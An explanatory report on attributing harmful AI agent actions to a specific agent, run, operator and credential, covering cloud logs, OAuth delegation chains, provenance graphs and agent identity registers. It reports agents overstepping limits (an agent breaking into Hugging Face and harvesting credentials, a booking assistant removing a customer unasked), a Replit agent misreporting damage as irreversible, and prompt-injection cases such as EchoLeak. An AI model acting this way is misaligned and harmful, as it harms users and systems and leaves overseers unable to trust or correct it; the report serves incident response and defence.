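# Identifying which AI agent acted, and under what access, after an incident

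## What investigators need to know first

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its staff had used a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched, but they could not tell who had deployed the agent or which language model it ran on (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On July 20, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

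An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads a task, requests an action such as a web search or a command on a server, receives the result, and continues until it finishes or something stops it. Its tools can let it delete files, move money or enter other people's systems. When an agent does harm, investigators need to establish attribution and provenance of access. Attribution links the action to the agent that took it and to the people behind that agent. Provenance of access covers who granted the permission the agent used, to whom they granted it, and how it reached the agent.

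Several kinds of record can help investigators identify which agent acted and what access it had. An identity register lists an organisation's agents with their owners, versions, approvals and credentials. A credential log shows which password, key or token a system issued or accepted, when, from where and for what. A lineage record links an action to the instructions, data, tool calls and other agents that led to it. A transcript stores the text the model received and produced.

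### Which agent

The question "Which agent did it?" can have at least five correct answers. The least specific is the name of the model. Many unrelated operators use the same model at the same time, so the name alone doesn't identify the operator, but an investigator can use it to find out which company might hold more records.

Investigators need to know the exact version of the system, which covers the release of the model and the software around it, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model and its tools). In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say every incident report should give the exact version, because investigators need it to re-create the incident and to group it with others that the same system caused. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), an independent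 playbook for the first four hours after an agent does damage, warns that providers update models silently, and that within weeks nobody may be able to say which version was running.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop. An operator may have hundreds of runs of an identical agent going at once, and an investigator has to find the one that did the damage, because its transcript might explain what happened. This requires an identifier that appears both in the agent's own records and in those of the systems it touched. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, lists such a session or trace identifier among the fields that every AI system should log, along with the time, the identity that acted, the prompt, the output, the model version and the tool calls.

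The operator is the level above the run, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the account it runs on. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines agent attribution at this level, as determining from an observed interaction which operator is responsible for deploying the agent. It distinguishes the operator from the vendor, the company that hosts the model, because a vendor can record every call to its model against an account and still not see what the agent did elsewhere.

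Finally, investigators need to know who gave the agent its task. This may be a customer or one of the operator's employees, but sometimes a schedule or another agent started the run. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, notes that agents may start sub-agents and pass work down long chains that their operators cannot always see. The human instruction can therefore be several steps removed from the agent that acted.

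Investigators may know one level without knowing the others. A company may be sure that the agent was its own but not know which of last night's runs was at fault, or it may have the full transcript of a run but no record of who set the task.

### Under what access

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is asking. An investigator who has found the credential used for an action still has to learn what it permitted at the time, who granted it, and whether anyone meant this agent to have it.

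It is easy to overlook that permitted access may be unintended, because most access systems check permission and have no record of intention. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company security, gives an example. An internal agent named SalesGenie, which is allowed to read sales reports, tries to open a highly sensitive strategic planning document. The agent and the employee who prompted it both hold valid certificates and have permission to read sales reports, so the conventional check lets the request through. The access log would accurately record access that nobody intended. Only the context reveals the problem. The employee works on financial-services accounts in one region, while the document contains company-level data used for financial reporting.

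An agent's tool may require no credential, the user or developer may have supplied one, or the agent may have created its own account. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record which of these applied, since the activity log does not always show it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agent instead harvested credentials from the machines it had entered. Asking the operator is a poor substitute for a record because, as AI Investigations observes, operators routinely underestimate what they granted. AI Investigations advises compiling an inventory from services' grant pages, configuration files and the operator's memory, then verifying it.

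When several agents share a service account (an account made for software rather than a person), the log shows them as a single actor. According to Infosecurity Magazine, shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens both hinder attribution. The magazine also calls for evidence of the permissions in force when the action occurred, which may differ from those approved at deployment.

### Four explanations for one log entry

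Suppose a log shows that a software-update agent's account deleted a company's firewall logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe one way this could happen, in which a malicious insider tells the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. But the same entry could appear if the agent had deleted the logs unprompted to make room for the patch, if a web page it consulted had contained an instruction to delete them, or if an outsider had stolen the agent's key and deleted them while no agent was running.

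| Explanation | Evidence that points to it | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the act | A transcript with a legitimate task, no instruction to do the harmful thing, and the steps by which the agent arrived at it | Permissions, approval rules, the agent's instructions or the model itself |
| A user ordered it | The order in the user's own prompt, tied to a login | The user's access, and the lack of a check on what that user may ask for |
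| Planted text redirected the agent | An instruction inside an email, web page or tool result that the agent read before it changed course | The source of the text, and the filtering of what the agent reads |
| An outsider used its credential | Use from an unfamiliar machine, or at a time when no run was active | The credential, and the leak through which it escaped |

On August 11, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report of a small incident at an Australian gym. An AI assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Its user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved removing anyone. The agent chose this action itself, so replacing its password would not have fixed the problem.

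If a user told the agent to act and the log records only the agent's identity, the log shows a permitted action by the agent's account but not who requested it. In the agencies' scenario, the insider did not belong to the privileged IT group. Security specialists call an agent used this way a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with few rights manipulates into doing what that person could not do directly.

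The effect of planted text, or prompt injection, is harder to separate from the agent's own choice. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, what the agent read) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out). They use EchoLeak as an example, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. All three kinds of cause were present. The scaffolding had failed to filter the input or the output, an attacker had placed a request in an inbox that Copilot could read, and the model had either failed to distinguish the hidden command from a trusted one or identified it and followed it anyway. Public advisories did not contain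 enough information to determine which. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning traces.

Even a full transcript can mislead investigators. Ezell and colleagues caution that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what produced its action. SC Media's response guide for agents therefore advises investigators to work from what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back, and to treat any summary of its reasoning as a supplement. Questioning the agent afterwards is even less reliable. The *First Hours* playbook treats an agent's account of itself as evidence to examine, never as testimony, and cites an incident at the software company Replit in which an agent falsely stated that the damage was irreversible. Running the task again may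 not help either, since the same prompt can lead to a different action. Investigators can rely more on whether the stored input contains a planted instruction than on anything the agent says about its motives.

Credential theft leaves the clearest evidence if the operator's records are complete, because the credential log shows a use that matches no run. If the records are incomplete, a missing run is only weak evidence of theft. The six agencies also describe a mixed case, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs "appear legitimate" because the actions are taken under a trusted identity.

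*First Hours* divides the possibilities differently, into five hypotheses. It groups orders from a malicious user with planted text as misuse, and separates plain malfunction from the pursuit of an unrequested goal. It also adds two hypotheses that the table leaves out: the operator set the permissions wider than intended, or the report is wrong and a human did it. The playbook advises investigators to consider several hypotheses at once and write down what evidence would distinguish them. That seems right, since an over-broad permission can accompany any of the table's four explanations.

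### What the answer decides

The most urgent decision is which credential to revoke. SC Media describes a common failure in which a team restricts the wrong identity because it didn't trace the chain of delegation. If one agent assigns work to others and issues them short-lived tokens, revoking the token of the agent that did the damage leaves the agent above it able to issue another.

The cause of an incident also determines which other actions investigators need to review. If a single run went wrong because of an odd task, they need to review the rest of that run. If a version has a fault, every run that used it is suspect. If someone stole a credential, investigators have to review everything anyone did with it since it leaked. If planted text caused the incident, they have to check every agent that read the same page or email, including agents that other organisations operate.

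Notification also depends on attribution, because an operator that does not know its agent entered someone else's system cannot tell the owner. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on June 18, 2026, and that the agency concerned, Services Australia, heard of it on September 10. Legal duties depend on which systems or data the agent touched and whose they were. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that European law has separate reporting rules for personal data, financial institutions and critical infrastructure. A victim who can name the vendor can also ask it to act. Chocron and colleagues write that a vendor that has found the responsible deployment could warn the operator, or throttle, suspend or terminate the agent.

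### Whether attribution comes first

Most response guides for AI systems place identity early. The Coalition for Secure AI puts attribution in the investigation phase, which precedes containment, and calls for forensic copies before any containment. By attribution it chiefly means working out who the attacker was and whether the attack was targeted, a sense carried over from intrusions by people. In SC Media's eight-stage guide, identifying the agent and its chain of delegation is the second stage, right after detection and before reconstructing what the agent did. Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June for investigating its Copilot and Azure AI services, which begins with who used the system, when, and through which service. For agents, it then covers which ones the organisation has deployed, what data they may read, and whether they used that authorisation as expected.

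The case for identifying the agent first is that responders need to know what to contain. Google Cloud advises customers who suspect a compromised agent to contact the owner of the affected resource, disable the service account, delete the instance behind the agent's identity, and withdraw the roles of the account named in the alert. Each step requires knowing which identity is involved. A Microsoft workflow tells responders to activate a kill switch immediately in critical incidents, but even that command requires the agent's identifier.

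The opposing view, that responders should stop the harm before asking who did it, is older than AI agents. The 2012 incident guide from NIST, the US standards institute, warned that identifying an attacking host can be "time-consuming and futile" and can keep a team from limiting the damage, as Walker reported at the time. The current edition, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), instead asks responders to balance a quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. For AI incidents, Microsoft still gives containment priority over investigation, while running the two in parallel. Its *Incident response readiness for AI systems* says that within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, a team should be able to carry out at least one containment action without waiting for the root cause.

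Hugging Face's experience partly supports the second view. The company closed the entry route, rebuilt its machines and revoked the stolen credentials without knowing whose agent it was facing. Chocron and colleagues take the case as proof that stopping harmful actions is distinct from identifying the deployment that produced them. They also note that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. Shutting an agent out of one victim's systems does not stop it from trying someone else's.

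An operator can always stop an agent before identifying it if the operator is willing to stop enough work, for instance by pausing a whole class of work when it cannot single out the run. This also stops legitimate work, and more of it when more agents share a credential. Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence, and *First Hours* ranks the ways of doing it by how much they destroy. Revoking the agent's credentials at the services it uses comes first, because the agent loses access but its working memory survives. Cutting the network and freezing the process come next. Killing the process is the last resort because it can erase the only record of why the agent acted.

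This narrows the disagreement over whether attribution comes first. To cancel the right token, investigators need to know which one the agent holds, but not who set the task. The case for attribution first is therefore strongest for the run and its credential. It is much weaker for the operator and the person who set the task when the harm is still going on.

There is little evidence yet on which order works better for agents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent", and AI Investigations says that its playbook has not yet been proven in real incidents. In May, two months before Hugging Face's announcement, Nelson (2026) of NIST was still asking in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* which incidents would justify new guidance. SC Media's guide offers a way to check in advance whether an organisation is able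 to put attribution first. The organisation picks any credential that an agent is using now and sees whether its records yield the complete chain from a human to that agent within two minutes. If they do not, tracing the chain will delay containment in a live incident.

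## How computer systems recorded access before AI agents

Most of the logs investigators consult after an agent does damage come from systems designed before AI agents existed. Engineers built these systems to record which account made a request, and assumed that a person or a predictable program was using the account. Some difficulties with agents come from weaknesses these records already had.

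### One entry in a cloud log

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, records requests to its services in a log called CloudTrail. In a guide for incident responders, AWS works through a break-in from September 22, 2025. An intruder found a flaw in a web application that let outsiders make its server send requests for them. The intruder had the server ask for its own temporary credentials, and so gained the use of a role called webdev. (In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or machine can take on for a limited time.) The intruder first tried to create a new user, which AWS refused, and six minutes later signed in to the AWS web console. The log entry for the sign-in contains these fields:

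| Field | Value in this entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The role webdev | The request used temporary credentials for this role | Who was holding the credentials |
| Session | The ID of one server | The credentials came from that server | Whether the request came from there too |
| Key | None given | When present, which key signed the request | Who had a copy of the key |
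| Source address | 75.3.231.105 | Where the connection to AWS came from | Who was at that address, or was relaying traffic through it |
| Action | Console sign-in, successful, without a second factor | What the requester asked for and whether AWS allowed it | Why the requester wanted it |
| Time | 15:59:29 UTC | When the request finished | When anyone planned or started it |

The identity field records whose credentials a request used, not necessarily who made the request. The entry is accurate, but the web application that normally uses the webdev role did not sign in to anything. The session field was more useful. For temporary credentials, it includes a session name, which in this case was the server's ID. This allowed AWS to trace the credentials to one compromised machine. Investigators would have learned much less from a generic name.

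The other fields have exceptions that an investigator needs to know. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the reference page for the identity fields, says that the key's identifier may be missing or blank for security reasons. When one of its own services makes a request, AWS records a domain name instead of a source address. The time comes from the clock of the machine that handled the request. CloudTrail may deliver an entry late or correct it afterwards, and in either case it adds a note giving the reason. For people who sign in through its Identity Center, AWS has replaced the user name with a permanent identifier, so the investigator has to look the person up in a directory.

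Investigators usually learn more by combining log entries than by reading one alone. In the AWS case, the same role and address recurred over an hour and a half. At 17:20 the intruder listed the AI models available in another AWS region, and five minutes later sent a prompt to one of them, Amazon Nova Pro. One field showed that the original credentials had come through an old version of the service that supplies them to programs on a server. That version gives out credentials in response to a basic request, which was consistent with the flaw in the web application. Another field linked the request for the list of models to the console sign-in. The log also showed that the model had received 944 tokens (word fragments) and produced 126, but it did not contain the text. AWS keeps prompts and responses in a separate log, and customers cannot recover them unless they had already switched that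 log on.

CloudTrail also lets investigators match records across two organisations. If one customer uses an encryption key that belongs to another, AWS writes an entry in each customer's log and puts the same identifier in both. Investigators want a common identifier like this when an agent enters someone else's system, but it works here because AWS keeps both logs.

### Accounts made for software

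The webdev role served as a service account. Companies need such accounts because some programs run when nobody is there to type a password. No particular person signs in to the account, so an entry under its name can be traced to a machine. To identify a person, the investigator needs other records, such as those showing who installed the program, who could change it, and whose request it was handling at the time.

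Sharing a role weakens the link further, because several servers can use the same one. AWS advises responders to look for all of them. Anyone who copies the credentials from one of these servers can act under the role from somewhere else. The role may also permit far more than the software needs. In the AWS case, the customer confirmed that the web application had no business reason to access AI models.

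An administrator can restore part of the link by requiring users to identify themselves when they take on an AWS role. CloudTrail then includes this "source identity" in the log entries for whatever they do in that role and in any role they move to from it. Red Canary, a security company, demonstrated this with a chain of roles in which the log entry for the final request still identified the original user. Without this setting, investigators may not be able to identify the user. AWS says they can trace a request for a role to the AWS service that made it or to the originating user's account, but a whole company may share one AWS account.

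Source identity is less helpful when no person started the work. For a scheduled job, the original identity may itself be a role, so the investigator still has to find out who set up the schedule.

### Impersonation and delegation

When software acts for a particular person, a log can show the person, the software or both. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving applications limited access to people's accounts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another at an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The new token can work by impersonation or by delegation.

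Under impersonation, the program receives some or all of the user's rights and becomes "indistinguishable from" the user to any service that accepts the token. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to tidy her inbox and it deletes a contract. With an impersonation token, the mail service's log would show that Ana deleted it. With a delegation token, the mail service receives both identities and can record them. Ana is the subject, whose rights are in use, and the assistant is the actor.

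A program that submits only the user's token can get only an impersonation token. To get a delegation token, it must also submit a token that identifies the actor, and even then the authorisation server decides whether to include both parties in the token it issues.

CloudTrail makes a similar distinction for outside companies that a customer has allowed into its account. In AWS's example, most of the entry refers to a role called Alice, and one field gives the account number of the outside company that made the request. An investigator who overlooked that field would attribute the request to Alice.

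In a token that follows the exchange standard, the actor appears in a field called "act". One act field can contain another, which allows the token to carry a chain. Suppose Ana asks a finance agent to pay a supplier, and the agent passes the payment to a sub-agent. Without its dates and technical addresses, the token that the sub-agent presents to the payment service might look like this:

```
{
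  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "finance-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the user. The outer act field identifies the sub-agent as the current actor, and the act field nested inside it identifies the finance agent, which had the work before the sub-agent. Another hand-over would add a new outer act field around these two.

An investigator could use the whole chain, but the payment service may not use it to decide whether to allow a payment. The standard requires whoever receives a token to base access decisions only on its top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the company had just discovered that the finance agent was compromised, the payment service could not use that agent's presence in the chain as grounds to reject the payment. The authorisation server would have to stop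 the payment earlier by refusing to issue the token. It can consult a related field, "may_act", which identifies in advance who may act for a user.

The new token is also largely independent of the old one, so cancelling Ana's token does not cancel the sub-agent's unless the system adds that feature. Responders may therefore have to cancel several tokens in a chain. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the authorisation server does not check which program is asking, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

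Even a correct chain may not identify the run, because many runs of the payment sub-agent may share one name. Systems also don't all write the chain in the same way. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard from April, notes that existing specifications provide the act field but no consistent way to use it across token types or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. Newer work on separate identities for agents tries to solve that problem.

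### The confused deputy

A complete chain of identities can still omit the cause of an action. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

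A log of this event could have correctly recorded when the compiler wrote to the billing file and that it had permission to do so. Hardy argues that the compiler's code was right when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission, but an investigator who relied only on the log would look for a fault in the compiler. In his view, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory. It could not keep the two apart or specify which one to use for a given file.

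A delegation record such as "the compiler, acting for this user" would have helped by identifying someone the investigator could question. But it would not have shown that the user supplied the file name while Tymshare supplied the permission, and that combination explains the loss. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some of its programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Under that design, the user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and presumably had none. Hardy was not writing about logs, but a record of which capability a program used would also help an investigator see whose authority the program used.

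Someone who plants text that redirects an AI agent is in the same position as the user who typed the name of the billing file. The name of the agent's account explains as little about what happened as the name of the compiler did.

### Provenance graphs

To find the cause of an action, an investigator needs to know what the program had taken in before it acted. Researchers have worked on automating this search since BackTracker, a 2003 tool. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes BackTracker as the start of reconstructing causes from audit data.

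BackTracker produces what researchers now call a provenance graph. *PIDSMaker* (2026) defines this as a directed graph whose nodes include processes (running programs), files and network connections. Its edges are interactions between them, such as a process reading a file, and are usually labelled with the operation type and time. The data come from system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or send something over the network.

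The investigator starts with something suspicious, such as a file with the wrong contents at time 10, and BackTracker goes through the log in reverse. If process C wrote the file at time 6, BackTracker adds C to the graph. If C read one file at time 5 and another at time 7, BackTracker adds only the first, because what C read at time 7 cannot have affected what it wrote at time 6. The search continues with whatever wrote that first file before time 5, and so on back towards the point where the intruder got in.

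In one test on a deliberately vulnerable machine, a day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Backward tracing reduced this to 5,281 objects. The developers then filtered out some frequently used files and helper programs, which left 24 objects. These were enough to show that the attacker had entered through the web server.

If an intruder steals a password, sends it out over the network and logs in with it later, BackTracker can trace the damage back to that login. It cannot connect the login to the theft, because the intruder kept the password outside the machine in between.

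Filtering was necessary because of a problem called dependency explosion. A long-running program takes in many inputs and produces many outputs, and system calls do not show which input led to which output. A cautious analysis therefore has to link every output to every input the program had received up to then. According to *ProGQL* (2025), the problem arises because most techniques identify dependencies mainly by checking that one event happened before another.

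*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who kept an email program and the Firefox browser open and, over 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. One email linked to a malicious page, from which the browser downloaded a program that opened a back door. An administrator who traced that program backwards would reach Firefox and then 225 network connections, any of which could have been the source. The connection closest in time went to Google, so picking it would have been a mistake.

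They solved this by dividing each long-running program into smaller units. They examined 94 such programs and found that every one had a loop that processes one input after another. They treated each pass through the loop as a separate actor and recorded when one pass handed work to another. In the Firefox example, this reduced the graph from 51 processes to 10 and identified the malicious email. Across their three simulated attacks, the graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from ordinary system-call logs.

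Researchers have made progress since then, partly through Transparent Computing, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that provenance analysis is still hard to scale, transfer between environments and get organisations to adopt. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes dependency explosion as a recurring challenge. According to *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), a recent system called Orthrus can reduce the nodes that need manual inspection from thousands to between 41 and 123, but an analyst still has to use those nodes to work out what the attacker did.

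### Influence carried by language

Provenance graphs omit a central cause of an AI agent's actions, the requests it receives in ordinary language. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker asks an agent to install a job that runs every hour. The agent writes a script and an entry for the system's scheduler. An hour later the scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. A system-level graph can link this connection to the script, and the script to the agent's process. It can't link them to the attacker's request, because the request was ordinary language inside an encrypted connection and the graph represents the agent's whole session as a single node. Bao and colleagues point out that whether writing to the scheduler's file is harmless or malicious depends on the request that prompted it.

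Sardianos and colleagues write that this sort of influence has "no kernel-observable edge", the kernel being the core of the operating system, which handles system calls. An investigator can see from those calls that an agent received some data and later ran a command. The model interpreted the data in between, but no system call corresponds to a sentence changing the model's choice of action. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which presents a kernel-level tracker made for agents, lists among the tracker's limitations that it does not capture what prompts mean. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that system logs rarely show how an agent's goal arose. Lineage records for agents are an attempt to supply this information.

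Taint tracking, in which software marks untrusted data and follows the marks through a program's memory, does not solve the problem either. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) explains why it fails when the data pass through a language model. In one of the paper's cases, a web page contains a confidential patient note and a hidden instruction to include it in a memo, reworded in an analyst's style. The agent does so, leaving no exact piece of the original text for a tracker to match. Text can also affect what an agent does without contributing any content. For example, an instruction to run a certain tool if an email mentions the word "urgent" only changes which tool the agent calls. An agent may also save a note in one session and use it days later in another, after the first session's marks have gone, unless they were stored with the note.

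The division into units that worked for browsers is less suited to agents. It works when each pass through the loop handles a mostly separate input, but an agent's context at each step includes the inputs and outputs of earlier steps. An email the agent read at the first step can therefore still influence the fiftieth. Sardianos and colleagues write that every token in a shared context is potentially a cause of every later action, and they consider this a more severe dependency explosion than the one Lee and colleagues set out to fix.

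## Separate identities for agents, 2024 to 2026

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving every running instance of an AI system its own identifier. The paper compared this to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find that aircraft's history. A user account does not serve this purpose because it does not distinguish between a user's sessions. An API token, the key a program presents to a service, usually identifies only a user or a device, and other services cannot use it to recognise the same agent. An operator could put the system's name in every request, but an attacker could copy the name.

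Chan and colleagues use "instance" to mean roughly one chat session, with a particular user and context window (the text the model is working from). For an agent, this is close to a single run. Each instance's ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as the system prompt, earlier incidents and the company running the system. The ID could also link an instance to the one that created it. If a user told an agent to run an influence campaign and it started a separate agent for each target, an investigator who found one of those agents could follow the link back to the original.

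Investigators also need to know that an ID is genuine and belongs to the instance that acted. Encrypted connections guard against someone altering an ID on its way to a service, and digital signatures guard against someone inventing one in a real company's name. To prevent someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different instance, the company has to bind the ID to the output of the right one. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make payments or contact people, and they wanted services to keep admitting systems without IDs, so an investigator could not count on finding one.

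South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, added a record of who had given the agent its authority. In their scheme, a user signs in with an identity provider (a service that confirms who people are) and registers an agent there. The agent can then show other services three tokens. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. An investigator with all three tokens would know who had authorised the agent, what it was allowed to do and when its permission expired.

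South and colleagues considered letting users write the limits in a delegation token in ordinary language, but concluded that this was too unreliable on its own because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggested that a model translate the user's sentence into exact rules about files and services, which the user would then check. Investigators could also compare the agent's actions with these rules.

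Organisations have adopted parts of both proposals. Google and Microsoft now offer separate identities for agents, and Google's logs can show the user as well as the agent. But each identity belongs to a deployed agent, which may have many runs. Delegation records are less widely used. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, found no widely deployed token format with an explicit delegation chain that others could verify cryptographically. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), one person's proposal, would add such chains to OpenID Connect, a common sign-in standard. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), a draft that expired in February 2026, described a consent procedure in which the user would approve a specific named agent.

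### What an identity register should contain

An organisation can keep a register of its own agents without waiting for a common standard. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) left open whether there should be a wider registry and how IDs would complement existing tools for investigating incidents. A register is more clearly useful inside one organisation, because the same people can control the register, the credentials and many of the logs.

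Products already supply part of such a register. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra, administrators can look up an agent's name, description, status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in logs, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. To investigate an incident, they would also need to know which version was running and which run made the change. A useful register would contain at least these fields:

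| Field | What to record | How investigators use it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A permanent identifier that no other agent will ever receive | To connect entries in different logs |
| Version | The model release, system prompt and scaffolding | To find other runs with the same fault |
| Run | An identifier for each execution and for the run that started it, if any | To find the right transcript |
| Owner | The person responsible for the agent | To reach someone who can stop it |
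| Approver | The person who granted each permission, and when | To trace the provenance of access |
| Purpose | The work for which the approver granted access | To compare permitted use with intended use |
| Tools | Each tool and what the agent may do with it | To establish what the agent could have done |
| Credentials | An identifier for each key or token, but not the secret itself | To match the agent to a credential log |
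| Start and end dates | Exact times for each agent, version, run, permission and credential | To exclude agents that were inactive or had no access |

The register must keep a history of its entries. Suppose an agent alters customer records on Monday and an administrator removes its editing permission on Tuesday. If the register contains only current permissions, an investigator who checks it on Wednesday will conclude that the agent could not have made the changes. The organisation should therefore add a dated entry whenever an owner, version, permission or credential changes, and keep the old one.

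Reusing identifiers causes a similar error. If a company gives a retired agent's identifier to a new agent, a search of old logs will lead to the wrong agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an Anthropic employee that does not represent the company's position, would prohibit such reuse. Each identifier would be permanent, and renaming an agent would not change it.

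An investigator joins the register to a credential log by finding the same credential identifier in both and checking that the logged action falls between that credential's start and end times. A single match identifies the agent or run the organisation issued the credential to. Several matches mean that agents shared the credential. If there is no match, the register is incomplete or someone obtained a credential outside the approved process.

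*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the minimum that systems should log about agents. It is a draft for the IETF, which develops internet standards. Each system would log the agent's identifier, any user it was acting for, the resource, the requested action and whether the system allowed it. It would also log the time, an identifier for the request or transaction, any risk assessment that affected the decision, and any withdrawal of access with its cause. Kasselman and colleagues want any tampering with these logs to be detectable. They advise logging an identifier or hash (a short fingerprint) of a token instead of the full token, because anyone who found the full token in a log might be able to use it.

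### An invented example: ten agents and one key

Suppose a retailer has ten agents that can edit its customer database, all using the same key. Between 14:02 and 14:08, something alters 400 records. The database log lists the key, the time and the content of every change. The agents run on the same servers, so the network address doesn't distinguish them.

The company's run schedule shows four runs during those six minutes, one each by agents 3 and 7 and two by agent 4. Suppose that one of agent 4's runs made the changes and, for now, that no one stole a credential. The table compares what investigators could establish from different records.

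| Records available | Remaining suspects | What stops if the company revokes the credential |
|---|---|---|
| The shared key | 10 agents | All 10 agents |
| The shared key and the run schedule | 3 agents, with 4 runs | All 10 agents |
| One credential per agent | 1 agent, with 2 runs | Agent 4, including the innocent run |
| One credential per run | 1 run | That run only |

The schedule rules out seven agents but does not make the key any easier to revoke. If the company trusted the schedule, it could reasonably pause the three active agents instead of revoking the key, and let the other seven work. But the schedule might not include a run that an employee had started by hand. And if an outsider had stolen the key, the thief would still have access to the database after the agents were paused.

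If agent 3 stopped at 14:05, it could not have made the later changes, but it might have made some of the earlier ones. Investigators could exclude it from the list only if they had reason to think that a single run had made all 400 changes.

With one credential per run, the investigators can go straight to the right transcript, and the company can stop that run without interrupting other work. The investigators still have to consider whether the credential leaked, but a thief would have had to obtain that credential before it expired. They also have to read the transcript to learn why the run changed the records.

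### How many organisations share accounts

Shared accounts for agents are common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, commissioned and financed the survey and helped to write the questions. Asked how agents' identities are usually represented, 43% said their organisations used shared or generic service accounts. The answers overlapped, with 52% reporting an application or workload identity (one belonging to a piece of running software), 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity, while 12% were unsure.

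These percentages count organisations, so they do not measure what share of agents use shared accounts. A company with hundreds of separately identified agents and one shared account would count in both groups. The figures therefore do not support the claim in the report's heading that "most" agents borrow an identity.

In the summary, Baron writes that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. This result is weaker than it first appears, because the 68% includes every organisation except the 32% that could do so "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever initiated it, though only 25% agreed strongly.

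Organisations also differ in how precisely they can stop an agent. To limit its access, 49% said they would disable its identity, 49% would revoke its active tokens and 42% would shut down the computing environment it ran in. Only 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke an agent's access if it misbehaved.

### Whose identity an agent should use

An agent can have its own identity, use its user's, or present a token that names both. The choice determines whose name appears in the log and whose permissions apply.

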